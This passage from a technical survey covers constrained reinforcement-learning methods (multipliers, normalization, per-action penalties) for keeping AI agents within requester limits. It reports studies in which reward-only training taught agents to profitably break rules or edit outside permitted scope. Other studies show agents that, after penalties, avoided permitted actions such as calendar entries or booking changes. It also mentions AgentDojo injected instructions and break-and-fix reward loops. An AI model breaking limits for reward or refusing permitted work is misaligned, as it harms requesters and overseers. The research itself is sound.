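A requester can understand "at most one job in ten" far more easily than a weight of 0.545, and can check it. If the true violation rate were 10% or higher, 29 independent attempts would all be free of violations less than 5% of the time. Checking a 1% limit to the same standard takes 299 attempts without a violation.

A ceiling also specifies the same violation rate as the model changes. Suppose training raises the success rate of Range freely on ordinary tasks from 80% to 90%. The tie point moves from 0.545 to 0.727, so a fixed weight of 0.7 no longer favours Stay inside but Range freely, with its 60% violation rate. Under a 10% ceiling, λ would rise to 0.727 and the violation rate would not change. Rescaling the task reward does not affect the solution either. If a success earns 10 points instead of 1, λ settles at ten times its former value. The step size still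 needs adjusting, so Stooke and colleagues also propose a way to make the updates independent of the scores' scales.

Girgis and colleagues found that ceilings worked clearly better than hand-set weights in simulated driving. With hand-set weights based on the initial model's weaknesses, their planner stayed on the drivable area in 76.5% of difficult real scenes. With a target of 99% and an adjustable multiplier, it did so in 92.8%. It still missed two targets by a wide margin; for example, it avoided at-fault collisions in 95.7% of scenes against a target of 99%. The test scenes were harder than most training scenes, and a ceiling applies only to the tasks where the program measures violations.

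Developers still have to choose a step size and a starting value for λ, and they need enough attempts to measure the violation rate. They also need to know roughly which ceilings the model can meet without giving up on its tasks.

### Limits with no permitted rate

Some prohibitions have no acceptable violation rate. If a requester forbids an agent to delete backups, deleting them in even one job out of a hundred is unacceptable. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues say that safety constraints such as collision avoidance "cannot be traded off against reward", yet their method also limits an average and uses λ to weigh it against the task.

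When violations increase success, training with a multiplier pushes the violation rate up towards the ceiling. In the 10% mixture for ordinary tasks, 4.5 of the 10 percentage points of violations are accidental slips under Stay inside, and the other 5.5 come from ranging freely. When Girgis and colleagues permitted 1% violations in a grid world, the multipliers adjusted so that the violation rates rose towards 1%. A developer who sets the ceiling to allow for accidents would therefore also be training the agent to commit other violations until it reaches the ceiling.

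Setting the ceiling to zero doesn't solve this. The measured violation rate can't fall below zero, so λ can never come down, and a single violation late in training raises it permanently. Stop is the only strategy in the example that never breaks the limit.

*Dynamic programming in constrained Markov decision processes* instead requires a loss to stay within its limit with probability one, and shows that this problem can be rewritten as an unconstrained decision process. For a coding agent, the practical equivalent is to make the forbidden action impossible. If the agent has write access only to the permitted folder, it cannot edit files elsewhere, so the reward needs no penalty for that limit. A permitted violation rate is easier to defend for limits that access controls cannot express, such as a ban on needless changes to settings that the agent sometimes has to edit.

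## Combining adjustable penalties with group-relative training

An adjustable multiplier λ can keep violations at a set limit only if raising it makes the agent more careful and lowering it allows more violations. GRPO divides the reward *u* − λ(1 − *c*) by the reward's standard deviation within the group, which also depends on λ. Girgis and colleagues show how this division interferes with the multipliers and avoid the problem by normalizing each score before weighting it.

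### One denominator for every term

Let *v*ₖ be 1 if an attempt broke limit *k* and 0 if it kept it. Adding the scores first gives each attempt the total

$$S = \lambda_u u - \sum_k \lambda_k v_k$$

where λ_u is the weight on the task reward. To compute the update, GRPO multiplies each attempt's distance from the group's mean total by the gradient of its log-probability, averages the results and divides by σ_S, the standard deviation of the totals. The average splits into a part for the task, *N*_u, and a part for each limit, *N*ₖ:

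$$g = \frac{\lambda_u N_u - \sum_k \lambda_k N_k}{\sigma_S}$$

*N*_u and *N*ₖ don't depend on the multipliers, but σ_S does. Raising one multiplier therefore changes the update by

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial \lambda_k} = -\frac{N_k}{\sigma_S} + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(S, v_k)}{\sigma_S^2}\, g$$

The term with *N*ₖ strengthens the push against breaking limit *k*, as intended. The other term is proportional to *g*, the whole update, so it also changes how strongly training reinforces success and discourages breaking the other limits. This second term usually shrinks the update, because violations usually lower the total, which makes the covariance negative.

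The table shows the effect in the earlier group of four attempts: a clean repair, a repair that included an edit outside the folder, and two failures that stayed inside it. The task reward has a weight of 1. As with fixed weights, a score's influence is its weight times its standard deviation, divided by σ_S.

| λ | σ_S | Influence of the task reward | Influence of the folder limit |
|---|---|---|---|
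| 0.5 | 0.41 | 1.21 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 1.15 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.22 |
| 4 | 1.50 | 0.33 | 1.15 |

Doubling the multiplier from 2 to 4 slightly reduces the influence of the folder limit and more than halves that of the task reward.

This changes the balance between groups. Girgis and colleagues describe it as a change in the relative weight of the terms, which isn't quite right within a single group, because σ_S divides every term alike and doubling λ still doubles the ratio of the two influences. In a group with no violations, σ_S doesn't depend on λ, so the task reward keeps its full influence. As λ rises, the agent increasingly learns the task from groups in which every attempt stayed inside the folder.

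As with a fixed weight, the size of the multiplier has no effect in a group where only the violation score varies. If every attempt in a group has the same violation score, differences in the task reward have full influence even when λ_u is close to zero. This may explain why a nearly maximal multiplier on a summed reward still failed to enforce its limit in the driving test of Girgis and colleagues.

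### Normalizing before weighting

Constrained GRPO, the method that Girgis and colleagues propose, repeats four steps:

1. The training program samples a group of attempts at each prompt and scores each attempt on the task and on every limit.
2. It normalizes the task reward and each violation score separately within the group, which gives *z*_u and *z*ₖ.
3. It combines them into the advantage λ_u*z*_u − Σλₖ*z*ₖ and updates the model with GRPO's usual clipping.
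4. It measures how often the batch broke each limit, and raises or lowers that limit's multiplier.

A softmax function converts the multipliers into positive weights that add up to 1, so raising one multiplier still lowers the other weights. Normalizing first removes only the coupling through σ_S.

The table compares the two orders for two groups of four attempts. In each group, one attempt left the folder, which is the group's only violation, and the figures are that attempt's advantages. The task reward again has a weight of 1.

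| λ | It alone succeeded, summed first | It alone succeeded, normalized first | All four failed, summed first | All four failed, normalized first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +1.73 | +1.56 | −1.73 | −0.17 |
| 0.9 | +1.73 | +0.17 | −1.73 | −1.56 |
| 1.5 | −1.73 | −0.87 | −1.73 | −2.60 |

The advantage falls steadily as λ rises if the program normalizes before summing, but if it sums first, the advantage either jumps from one extreme to the other at λ = 1 or doesn't change with λ.

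Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their update no longer follows the original Lagrangian exactly. As in GDPO, dividing each score by its own standard deviation changes the weight of a violation relative to a success, here from λ to λσ_u/σ_v, where σ_v is the standard deviation of the violation score. The ratio σ_u/σ_v varies with the difficulty of the task. If it were the same for every prompt, the multiplier would just settle at a different value.

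Suppose the coding agent mostly stays inside the folder and the groups are large. The violation score has a standard deviation of 0.22 on both ordinary and hard tasks, while the task reward's standard deviation is 0.5 on ordinary tasks and 0.2 on hard ones. With a multiplier of 0.6, the penalty for one violation then equals the reward for about 1.4 successes on ordinary tasks but only 0.54 on hard ones. If the violation rate across both kinds of task is limited to 10%, the agent would use the remaining room under the limit on hard tasks, although working outside the folder gains more successes per violation on ordinary ones. Overall success would be 29.4%, only slightly below the best possible 29.7%, but people with hard tasks would face a violation rate of 15% instead of 5%.

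### The gridworld test

Girgis and colleagues first tested the method on a 10-by-10 grid. The agent starts at a random square and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a random goal within 80 steps. A fifth of the squares are lava, which the agent should avoid. The agent's battery loses 5% of its charge at every step and should stay above 10%, and the agent can stand still to recharge. The ceiling on violations of each limit was 1%. Training lasted 512,000 episodes, with groups of eight attempts and five random seeds.

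With summed scores, both violation rates fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small. With separate normalization, the rates rose towards their 1% ceilings, and results differed less between seeds. A requester might welcome near-zero violations, but the agents trained on summed scores were worse at reaching the goal in further runs, one with only the lava limit and one with a looser battery ceiling of 10%. In the run with the looser ceiling, the effective penalty increased too much whenever violations began to rise.

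A comparison with fixed weights suggests the same cause. Girgis and colleagues tried nine lava weights from 0 to 1. When they summed the scores, the smallest nonzero weight, 0.01, cut lava visits nearly to the minimum. When they normalized the scores separately, visits fell gradually as the weight rose, and the agent reached the goal more often. A likely reason is that an untrained agent rarely reaches the goal, so many early groups differ only in their violations, and GRPO scales even a tiny penalty up to full size.

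Other work uses similar methods outside toy environments. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), a benchmark for clinical agents, tests Constrained GRPO with separate normalization among other methods. *HIPO* (2026) uses an adjustable multiplier when the user's instructions compete with the developer's standing instructions in the system prompt. It maximizes usefulness to the user while requiring a minimum average compliance with the system prompt.

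### Faithful GRPO: fixed against adjustable multipliers

Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful GRPO*, apply the same approach to models that answer spatial questions about images. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on its answers and their format, accuracy rose from 57.7% to 65.1% over 1,000 steps. Over the same period, the share of responses whose reasoning contradicted the final answer rose from 7.4% to 26.1%. They therefore added three constraints:

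- **Consistency:** in at least 95% of cases, a judge model must find that the reasoning leads to the final answer.
- **Semantic grounding:** on average, at least 95% of the sentences that describe the image must be accurate.
- **Spatial grounding:** the boxes that the model draws around objects must match the correct regions with an average score of at least 0.7 (the paper's table of settings gives 0.65).

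The averages for consistency and semantic grounding include only responses with correct answers. Otherwise, the model could meet the constraints by reasoning coherently to wrong answers. The equivalent for the coding agent would be to measure violations only among successful attempts. Stopping would then no longer improve the measured rate, but the measurement would exclude forbidden edits in failed attempts.

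Each multiplier starts at 1, stays between 0 and 5, and changes by 0.05 times the shortfall from its threshold. A steady shortfall of 10 percentage points would take 200 updates to raise a multiplier from 1 to 2. The training program combines the scores as GDPO does, with groups of five attempts and the multipliers as weights. GDPO's batch step reintroduces a denominator that depends on the multipliers, but this denominator is the same for the whole batch. *CorrGRPO* (2026) shows that changing GDPO's final denominator multiplies the whole gradient by one factor, so the step affects the size of the update but not the balance between groups.

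The table shows average accuracy and the share of inconsistent responses on seven tests.

| Training | Accuracy | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 65.2% | 26.1% |
| Consistency and spatial grounding added to the reward | 65.0% | 4.2% |
| Consistency and spatial grounding multiplied into the reward | 63.5% | 19.6% |
| Consistency constraint only | 66.2% | 0.5% |
| All three scores, multipliers fixed at 1 | 66.3% | 1.1% |
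| All three constraints, adjustable multipliers | 67.2% | 1.7% |

Fixed multipliers account for nearly all of the improvement in consistency. Letting the multipliers adjust raised accuracy by another 0.8 points and inconsistency by 0.6. A ceiling on inconsistency should have this effect when the fixed penalty is stricter than necessary, because the multiplier falls and the task gets more weight. But the accuracy gain could be chance, since the figure is an unweighted average that includes tests of only 150 and 300 questions. Semantic grounding rose from 72.7% with the task reward alone to 86.0% with all three constraints. This is below the 95% target, although a different model judged the final tests.

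The experiment provides less evidence about normalization, because the runs that added or multiplied the scores left out semantic grounding, and no run applied adjustable multipliers to a summed reward. Kancheti and colleagues also give a mistaken reason for normalizing each score separately. They point out that a score has no effect under ordinary GRPO if it is the same for every attempt in a group, and present separate normalization as the solution. But such a score equals its own mean, so it is zero after separate normalization too. Separate normalization can, however, keep a score that varies only slightly from being outweighed by the others.

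### One multiplier for each budget

In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters to complete tasks in simulated apps and in a text-based gridworld. Each request sets its own budget of turns, app calls or generated tokens, and the agent sees how much remains after every turn.

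To keep low overspending on generous budgets from offsetting frequent overspending on tight ones, Lamb and colleagues set a separate 5% ceiling, with its own multiplier, for each of six training budgets. For an attempt with budget *b*, the reward is

$$u - \Lambda_b\, o, \qquad \Lambda_b = \frac{\lambda_b}{p(b)}$$

where *o* is 1 if the agent overspent and *p*(*b*) is the share of training requests with that budget. Dividing by *p*(*b*) keeps a rarely sampled budget from getting a weaker constraint. With six equally common budgets, the penalty Λ_b is six times the multiplier.

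Lamb and colleagues update the model with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation or the attempt's length. The gradient of the Lagrangian weights each attempt's log-probability gradient by its penalized reward. Subtracting the mean preserves this gradient apart from a constant factor of 1 − 1/*G*, which is 7/8 for groups of eight. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't preserve it, because the divisor differs from group to group. Dividing by length weakens the penalty per token on long failures and can encourage the model to make them longer, which is a particular problem for an agent that has to save tokens.

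The resulting advantage is

$$A = (u - \bar u) - \Lambda_b\,(o - \bar o)$$

where bars denote group means. At tight budgets early in training, every attempt in a group may both fail and overspend, which leaves the model nothing to learn from. Lamb and colleagues address this with a second penalty, which grows with the amount of overspending and reaches 0.5 at twice the budget. For the folder limit, a similar penalty could grow with the number of files edited outside.

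The training departs from the theory in two ways. The total penalty can't exceed 1, so an overspending success never scores below a failure within budget. If even the maximum penalty is too weak, overspending can stay above 5% indefinitely. The program also discards some attempts with negative advantages, so that they make up at most a quarter of the batch. Lamb and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown the filtered update to be an unbiased estimate of the Lagrangian gradient.

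They compared ten budget-based rewards by the share of tasks that each agent completed within budget. On average, the multiplier alone fell 7.5 percentage points short of the best method at each budget. With the penalty for size added, the gap was 2.9 points, the smallest of the ten. A plain gate had a gap of 3.3 points. The measure favours the gate, because it counts exactly what the gate rewards, while the multiplier method also rewards some successes over budget. A fixed reward of −1 for going over budget generally produced the highest compliance, but its gap was 6.0 points.

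The multiplier may also have risen too slowly. If the 9-billion-parameter model overspent 30% of the time at some budget, the multiplier would rise by 0.015 per update and take about 67 of the run's 120 updates to reach 1. Most comparisons use one training run per method. When Lamb and colleagues repeated one of the weaker methods with other seeds, results at intermediate budgets differed by around 10 points, so the difference between 2.9 and 3.3 is not meaningful.

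### Dividing by the standard deviation or leaving it out

Constrained GRPO puts scores with different units on a common scale, but the penalty for a violation then varies between prompts. Lamb and colleagues keep the penalty at Λ_b successes for every request with the same budget. This suits their problem because they score success and overspending as 0 or 1 and measure the amount of overspending as a fraction of the budget. A developer who combined test results with a count of changed lines, for example, would have to choose a scale by hand.

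Leaving out the division also reduces the extra weight given to rare successes. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) shows that dividing by the standard deviation acts as an adaptive step size. In a group of eight, a lone success has an advantage of 2.65 with the division, compared with 1 for each success when half the attempts succeed. Without it, the advantages are 0.875 and 0.5, so the ratio falls from 2.65 to 1.75. In Liu and colleagues' tool-calling test, a model trained without the division never learned the required format, although that test used fixed weights. Girgis and colleagues didn't test an update that only subtracts the mean, and Lamb and colleagues didn't test separate normalization, so their experiments don't show which is better.

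The two ideas could also work together. If the coding agent had one multiplier for ordinary tasks and another for hard ones, each could adjust to the spread of scores on its own tasks. Separate normalization would then no longer shift violations from one kind of task to the other, though it could still shift them between easier and harder prompts of the same kind.

Another option is to add a penalty after the division, so that the denominator can't weaken it. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) does this for a simulated hybrid vehicle that must end a trip with its battery near a target level. The method subtracts multiplier penalties from the reward and normalizes the result, using a minimum denominator so that tiny differences don't become large advantages. It then subtracts another penalty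 for missing the target. This penalty grows while too few runs meet the target and shrinks otherwise.

They prove that a large enough penalty of this kind ranks every run that meets the target above every run that misses it. In the group of four whose only success left the folder, the success has an advantage of +1.73 and the honest failures have −0.58, so a penalty above 2.31 would reverse their order. In the vehicle test, the method sustained compliance 75.4% of the time, compared with 27.4% for PPO with multipliers, and its return was within 3.7% of the optimum. Removing either the multipliers or the added penalty worsened the results. The vehicle's controller is much smaller than a language model, and its only limit applies at the end of the trip.

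## Charging agents for violations along the way

Most of the designs so far score a violation once, at the end of the attempt. But an agent fixing a bug may take dozens of actions, such as reading files, running tests and editing code. Because GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, a penalty for one edit outside the limit also discourages the careful reading and testing around it. These side effects tend to cancel over many attempts, because harmless actions also occur in attempts that stayed within the limit, but this takes longer when attempts are long and violations are rare.

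The check also has to cover the whole history, since an agent can break a limit early without the final result showing it. Shen keeps a running record for this reason. In one kind of task, an agent that publishes work based on an outdated report can renew the report afterwards, but the earlier publication still counts as a violation. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends counting violations per step for limits that must always hold, and per attempt for decisions about release. It also suggests recording how many steps pass before the first violation, to distinguish agents that break a limit at once from those that do so only after many steps.

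### One penalty per attempt or one per violation

A developer can penalize the agent once per attempt, add up a penalty for each violation, or assign each penalty to the action that broke the limit.

| Design | Actions that the penalty discourages | Cost of a second violation | Signal when every attempt broke the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One penalty per attempt | All of them | None | None |
| One penalty per violation, in the end score | All of them | Full | Only if the counts differ |
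| One penalty on each violating action | The violating ones | Full | Yes, unless normalization removes it |

The penalty for a second violation matters when the first was an accident. Stay inside leaves the folder by mistake in 5% of attempts. If each attempt is penalized only once, further outside edits then add no penalty. On ordinary tasks, Range freely succeeds in about 92% of the attempts in which it leaves the folder, compared with 50% for Stay inside, so after an accident the agent would do best to edit freely for the rest of the attempt. If every further outside edit instead carries a penalty of 0.7, even one outweighs the 0.42 gain in the chance of success.

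Charging per violation requires a unit that the agent can't manipulate. If the program counts commands, a script that changes ten files incurs the same charge as a single edit, so the program should count files instead. The total charge can also grow to far exceed the task reward. The PPP reward of Sun and colleagues charges for each bad question, but it adds the charges to a single score at the end and clips the total.

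Scoring the whole attempt helps when the order of events matters. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), a judge compares complete attempts and awards up to 3 points for safety. The judge can rank an agent that refuses at the start above one that aborts late, even if neither took a forbidden action.

*Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of two coding models, combines penalties for individual steps with a test result at the end. If a tool call fails, the training program applies a penalty of 0.05 to the tokens of that step only. Nearly all the remaining signal comes from the final test result. The penalties target errors rather than violations of limits, but a program that detects edits outside the allowed scope could apply them in the same way.

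### Separate channels for outcome and path

Li and Shi build their method, RLVP, around this kind of targeted charge. One channel scores the outcome as usual. In the other, a fixed program looks at each action and the situation just before it. A violation brings a penalty of −λ on the tokens of that action, and an action that meets an outstanding obligation, such as checking a precondition, earns a credit of +β. The training program normalizes the two channels separately and then combines them. In outline, action *t* of attempt *i* has the advantage

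$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{outcome}} + A_{i,t}^{\text{path}}$$

The first term is the same for every action in an attempt, while the second varies by action. If an agent completes a repair but makes one out-of-scope edit, training can therefore reinforce the diagnosis and discourage the edit.

A test on four-stage file-handling tasks suggests that the placement of the penalties and credits matters. When Li and Shi moved them into the end score, the agent needed about twice as many episodes to reach the target success rate. With the outcome reward alone, 65% of training iterations had no effect because every attempt failed. Adding the second channel, which gave the agent something to learn from even then, reduced that share to 8%.

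The main experiments used synthetic system-administration and customer-service tasks with rules such as reading a file before changing it and not repeating a request that someone has just refused. Li and Shi trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on new instances. Where training on the outcome alone led to violations in almost every episode, training on both channels kept success high and left nearly all episodes free of violations. The agents took about as many actions as before, so they did not avoid violations simply by doing less.

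Unlike the folder limit, the rules in these tasks don't affect whether an attempt succeeds, so obeying them need not cost anything.

Li and Shi also trained Qwen3-4B on TerminalBench, where the agent runs real shell commands in a container and the program flags destructive ones. The table shows averages and standard deviations over five runs.

| Measure | Outcome only | Outcome and penalty |
|---|---|---|
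| Tasks solved | 12.2% ± 7.6 | 9.7% ± 6.0 |
| Violations per episode | 3.71 ± 0.52 | 0.66 ± 0.63 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 4 | about 13 |

The agent trained with the penalty took about three times as many productive actions, so passivity does not explain the drop in violations. Violations per productive action fell from about 0.9 to 0.05. But task success was too low to show whether the penalty reduced it. The difference of 2.5 percentage points has a standard error of about 4.3, so the penalty may have had no effect on task success or may have eliminated most of the agent's few successes.

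A software repair test has the same weakness, but more severely. An 8-billion-parameter agent solved essentially no tasks with either reward. It took about 1.5 productive actions per episode with the outcome reward alone, and adding the second channel raised this to 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in another. Li and Shi acknowledge that part of the increase was built into the design, because the agent earned credit for running tests and making edits. Penalized behaviour also became rarer.

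### When action penalties lead to avoidance

Li and Shi trained an agent on a simulated airline service desk and penalized it for breaking general rules about the order of steps. Those rules had little to do with what the customers needed, and within a few iterations the agent stopped taking the actions that could break them. Rules derived from the airline's own policy avoided this problem but didn't beat training on the outcome alone. With one set of them, the training reward rose from 0.10 to 0.35, while with the outcome reward alone it rose from 0.09 to 0.50.

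Li and Shi therefore advise developers to penalize specific forbidden actions, never a lack of progress, and to keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act. They also pair each penalty with a credit for the permitted alternative, show the agent a few compliant examples early on, and phase out the extra rewards once it complies reliably. In the synthetic tasks, penalties without the credits and examples did not reliably produce success and compliance across runs.

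The examples matter because a credit can only reinforce behaviour that the agent tries. In one test, the agent had to read an access file and request permission before changing a protected file; otherwise the change had no effect, even though the tool reported success. The agent never tried these steps, and every method that relied on rewards alone ended with no successes. After Li and Shi added one demonstration, the agent solved all the new test cases.

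*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses a formal language to state rules about the order of tool calls, such as getting approval before deploying. A program scores each attempt against the rules, and the score serves as a training reward. On patterns not seen in training, accuracy rose by 38 percentage points and compliance by 17.5. Here, working toward one goal helps with the other, because following the correct procedure helps the model find the answer.

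### Finding the action at fault

A program that charges the action in which a violation appears may miss the decision that caused it. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Of Errors and Echoes*, illustrate this with a shopping agent that should buy item A using only a gift card. Their method, ECHO, assigns responsibility as follows:

| Step | What the agent does | Charge or credit |
|---|---|---|
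| 1 | Selects item B | Half the penalty for the wrong item |
| 2 | Checks the stock of B before anything reveals the mistake | None |
| 3 | Continues with B after the mistake becomes visible | The other half |
| 4 | Switches back to A | A credit, limited by the penalty for step 1 |
| 5 | Pays by credit card | A separate penalty |

Steps 1 and 3 also receive their own penalties, separate from the shared penalty for the wrong item. A language model reads the full attempt to find possible errors and repairs. It then judges up to eight selected actions again, using only what the agent could see at the time, so that earlier choices aren't faulted because of later information.

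ECHO caps repair credit at a fraction of the original penalty so that the agent can't gain reward by breaking something and fixing it. Without the cap, an agent that was penalized 0.3 for an outside edit and credited 0.5 for reverting it would gain 0.2 each round. With a clipping range of 0.2, Diao and colleagues' bound allows a fraction of up to two thirds, so a penalty of 0.3 would allow a credit of at most 0.2. The guarantee assumes that the judge traced the error to the right action.

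A long attempt can also dilute the penalty on a short action. If a forbidden command takes up 10 of 2,000 tokens and the update averages over all tokens, the penalized tokens make up only 0.5% of the average. ECHO averages within each action first and then adds the results, so the penalty doesn't shrink as the attempt gets longer.

ECHO scored highest on five of six tool-use tests at both 4 and 8 billion parameters. On the multi-turn part of BFCL-v3, the 8-billion-parameter model reached 49.17%, against 43.70% for the next best. The competing models came from other projects with their own training environments, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the credit scheme. The tests also measure general tool use rather than whether an agent obeys a requester's limits.

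### Tasks in which breaking a rule pays

Shen used the simplest design, one penalty per attempt, on tasks where the reward conflicts with the rules, because some way of breaking them earns more than any compliant attempt could. In symbols, with *V* for the task reward,

$$V^{*}_{\text{compliant}} \;\le\; U \;<\; V(\text{violating attempt})$$

*U* is a calculated upper bound on what a compliant agent can earn. The program confirms the conflict by running one compliant and one violating solution through the same tools the agent will use. The bound also separates violations that bring an advantage, because they earn more than *U*, from those that don't.

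Shen starts with a working simulation, such as the computing jobs with a cap on outside requests. A language model then turns it into a workplace scenario with instructions that state the rules. The eight types of task include allocating resources and repairing software with valid test evidence. The training and test sets contain more than 800 tasks.

A single penalty λ makes compliance the best policy if it exceeds the extra reward the agent could gain by breaking the rules. On one computing task, the agent completed 0.708 of the work under the tight cap and all of it under the higher cap, so breaking the tight cap could add at most 0.292. Shen set the penalty at 1, more than three times that amount.

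Training on the task reward alone taught the model to break rules. On nine computing tasks, the original model broke no rules in 36 attempts, while the trained model broke at least one in 32 of 36. On the repair tasks, where the reward depended on published reports, the model committed violations that raised its reward in 1 of 48 attempts before training and in all 48 after. When it had full permission, the share of repair work it actually did fell from 0.93 to 0.21. An agent trained on the same tasks with the penalty for violations broke no rules in 96 attempts, but its share of repair work done was 0.81, still below the original model's 0.93.

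Shen also tested more widely how agents responded to permission, using 24 new computing tasks. There were four caps, ranging from no outside requests to enough for all the work, and each was worded in two ways. In another test, each account had its own cap, a kind of rule that had not appeared in training.

| Permission | Measure | Before training | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
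| None or limited | Profitable violations in 288 attempts | 10 | 135 | 1 |
| Full | Legitimate use of the larger cap in 96 attempts | 52 | 94 | 94 |
| Full | Work completed (out of 1) | 0.750 | 0.987 | 0.981 |
| Limited per account | Profitable violations in 96 attempts | 15 | 75 | 3 |
| Limited per account | All violations in 96 attempts | 33 | 78 | 15 |

When Shen gave no permission, the agent trained with the penalty completed about 31% of the work, the same as before training. When Shen gave full permission, it completed nearly as much as the agent trained on the task alone. But it still broke the per-account rule in 16% of attempts, mostly in ways that brought no extra reward.

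The agent trained with the penalty also followed the rules more often on some unfamiliar tasks. In one set, the owner changed the requirements for evidence after the agent had a passing report. The agent trained with the penalty finished within the rules in 89% of attempts, compared with 53% for the agent trained on the task alone and 67% for the original model. When both requirements and permissions changed, the figures were 56%, 45% and 42%, respectively. All three agents completed the work in every attempt, so measuring task completion alone would have shown no difference between them.

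The penalty's effect was weaker when agents trained on the repair tasks were tested on new resource-allocation tasks. The agent trained with the penalty broke a rule in 39 of 62 attempts, the same as the original model, while the agent trained on the task alone did so in 46. The penalty prevented training from increasing violations but did not reduce them below the original model's rate.

Adding the penalty late was much less effective than using it from the beginning. Shen took an agent that had already learned to break the rules and continued training it, either on the task alone or with the penalty added. On computing tasks, the first version broke a rule in 44 of 48 attempts and the second in 34 of 48. A single penalty per attempt works poorly at that stage. If 92% of attempts break a rule, then in about half of all groups of eight every attempt gets the same deduction, and normalization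 removes it. Penalizing each request over the cap would still distinguish a small excess from a large one.

### Learning from refused calls

*Policy-Verified Self-Training* uses a program that many agents already have at deployment, which refuses forbidden tool calls. The agent first generates several attempts at each task without the program blocking anything. The program then replays every call with the information available when the agent made it, and marks the calls it would have denied. Fine-tuning at this stage uses only attempts that completed the task with no marked calls, so one violation excludes the whole attempt.

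A second stage applies preference training to pairs of attempts at the same task. One is a kept attempt, and the other contained a denied call and is cut off right after the turn with that call. Training makes the kept attempt more likely relative to the other. An attempt that succeeded by breaking a rule can therefore serve as a bad example, whereas the first stage only leaves it out.

The tests used AgentDojo, where an attacker has planted instructions in the data the agent reads. Many of the violations are therefore actions the attacker asked for, not shortcuts to the user's goal. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on new tasks. The last three rows add preference training to the filter in the third row.

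| Training | Attempts with a violation | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | 35.5% |
| Successful attempts | 30.8% | 35.4% |
| Successful attempts without a denied call | 28.8% | 40.2% |
| Bad examples: attempts cut at the denied call | 10.3% | 39.9% |
| Bad examples: any failures | 20.2% | 45.1% |
| Bad examples: failures without a violation | 31.9% | 41.0% |

Filtering alone changed little, because most successful attempts already had no violations. Most of the improvement came from showing the model violations as bad examples. Cutting those examples at a random turn instead of at the denied call raised the violation rate from 9.2% to 16.9% in a single run. However, the confidence interval for the difference reached zero on tasks that all versions completed without technical errors. The evidence that the bad examples need to include violations is therefore stronger than the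 evidence that training must identify the exact action that caused the violation.

Part of the gain came from the agent avoiding actions, including permitted ones. On travel tasks, the completion rate fell from 33.3% to 16.7%, and the agent stopped creating calendar entries even when the user wanted one. Permitted money transfers fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 attempts. According to the paper, a model needs to see an action in both permitted and forbidden situations to learn the difference, but this wasn't enough for the calendar tool, which had 25 legitimate uses in the data. In a simulated airline service desk, the agent changed no bookings in 60 conversations after preference training. It still passed 31.7% of them, presumably those where it was right to change nothing.

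### Task scores, conduct and credit for failures in one coding model

*KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (KwaiKAT Team, 2026) combines several of these ideas in the reward for a coding agent:

| Part of the reward | When it applies | What it scores |
|---|---|---|
| Core task score | Every attempt | Full marks only if the tests for the bug and all the regression tests pass |
| Behaviour constraints | Every attempt, whatever the result | Penalties for faulty tool calls, repeated text, leftover debugging files and similar faults |
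| Failure incentives | Failed attempts | Credit for finding the relevant files and for the share of tests passed |

The core score has the largest weight. Like the second channel in RLVP, the failure incentives address groups in which no attempt solves the task, but they reward progress rather than conduct. A separately trained judge also checks for faults that fixed rules can't easily detect, such as failing to reproduce a bug before changing the code.

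The listed penalties concern whether the agent works in an orderly way, not whether it stays within the requester's limits. A penalty for edits outside those limits would fit among the behaviour constraints because they also apply to failed attempts. It would have to outweigh both the core score and the failure incentives, since an outside edit can raise the share of tests passed even when the repair is incomplete.

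KwaiKAT trains with PPO instead of GRPO, using a second model, the critic, to predict the final reward at each point. One reason is that some coding tools split a session into several pieces with different beginnings, which makes group comparisons hard to define. Another is that PPO can assign credit turn by turn. In the simplest case, without discounting, the advantage of a turn is

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

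where *r*ₜ is any reward or penalty for that turn and *V* is the critic's prediction before and after it. Suppose an outside edit raises the predicted reward from 0.5 to 0.9. With a penalty of 0.3, the edit still has an advantage of +0.1, and training reinforces it. With a penalty of 0.7, its advantage is −0.3. So even a charge on exactly the right action deters it only if the charge exceeds what the action adds to the expected reward.

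## What errors in judging the limits do to each design

Every penalty, gate and ceiling depends on a judge, either a program or a model, to detect violations, and both kinds make mistakes. A file comparison will rarely get the folder limit wrong, but a language model that looks for needless configuration changes will err more often. Let *f* be the false-alarm rate, the share of attempts within the limit that the judge marks as violations. Let *m* be the miss rate, the share of violations that the judge marks as compliant.

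### Errors that fall on every strategy alike

Suppose first that the judge is equally likely to err whatever strategy the agent used. An attempt whose true intent score is *c* then receives, on average,

$$m + (1 - f - m)\,c$$

Under addition, the constant *m* doesn't affect how strategies rank. The factor 1 − *f* − *m* is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, derives the same factor for training on a single reward.

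Under additive weighting, judging errors reduce the effective weight to *w*(1 − *f* − *m*), where *f* is the false alarm rate and *m* is the miss rate. With 10% false alarms and 20% misses, *w* has to exceed 0.78 instead of 0.545 before Stay inside earns more than Range freely on ordinary tasks. A developer who kept *w* at 0.7 would have an effective weight of 0.49. Stay inside would still earn more on hard tasks, but Range freely would earn more on ordinary tasks, and the violation rate on those would rise from 5% towards 60%.

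Under a gate, misses pay the agent for forbidden successes. On ordinary tasks the average rewards are

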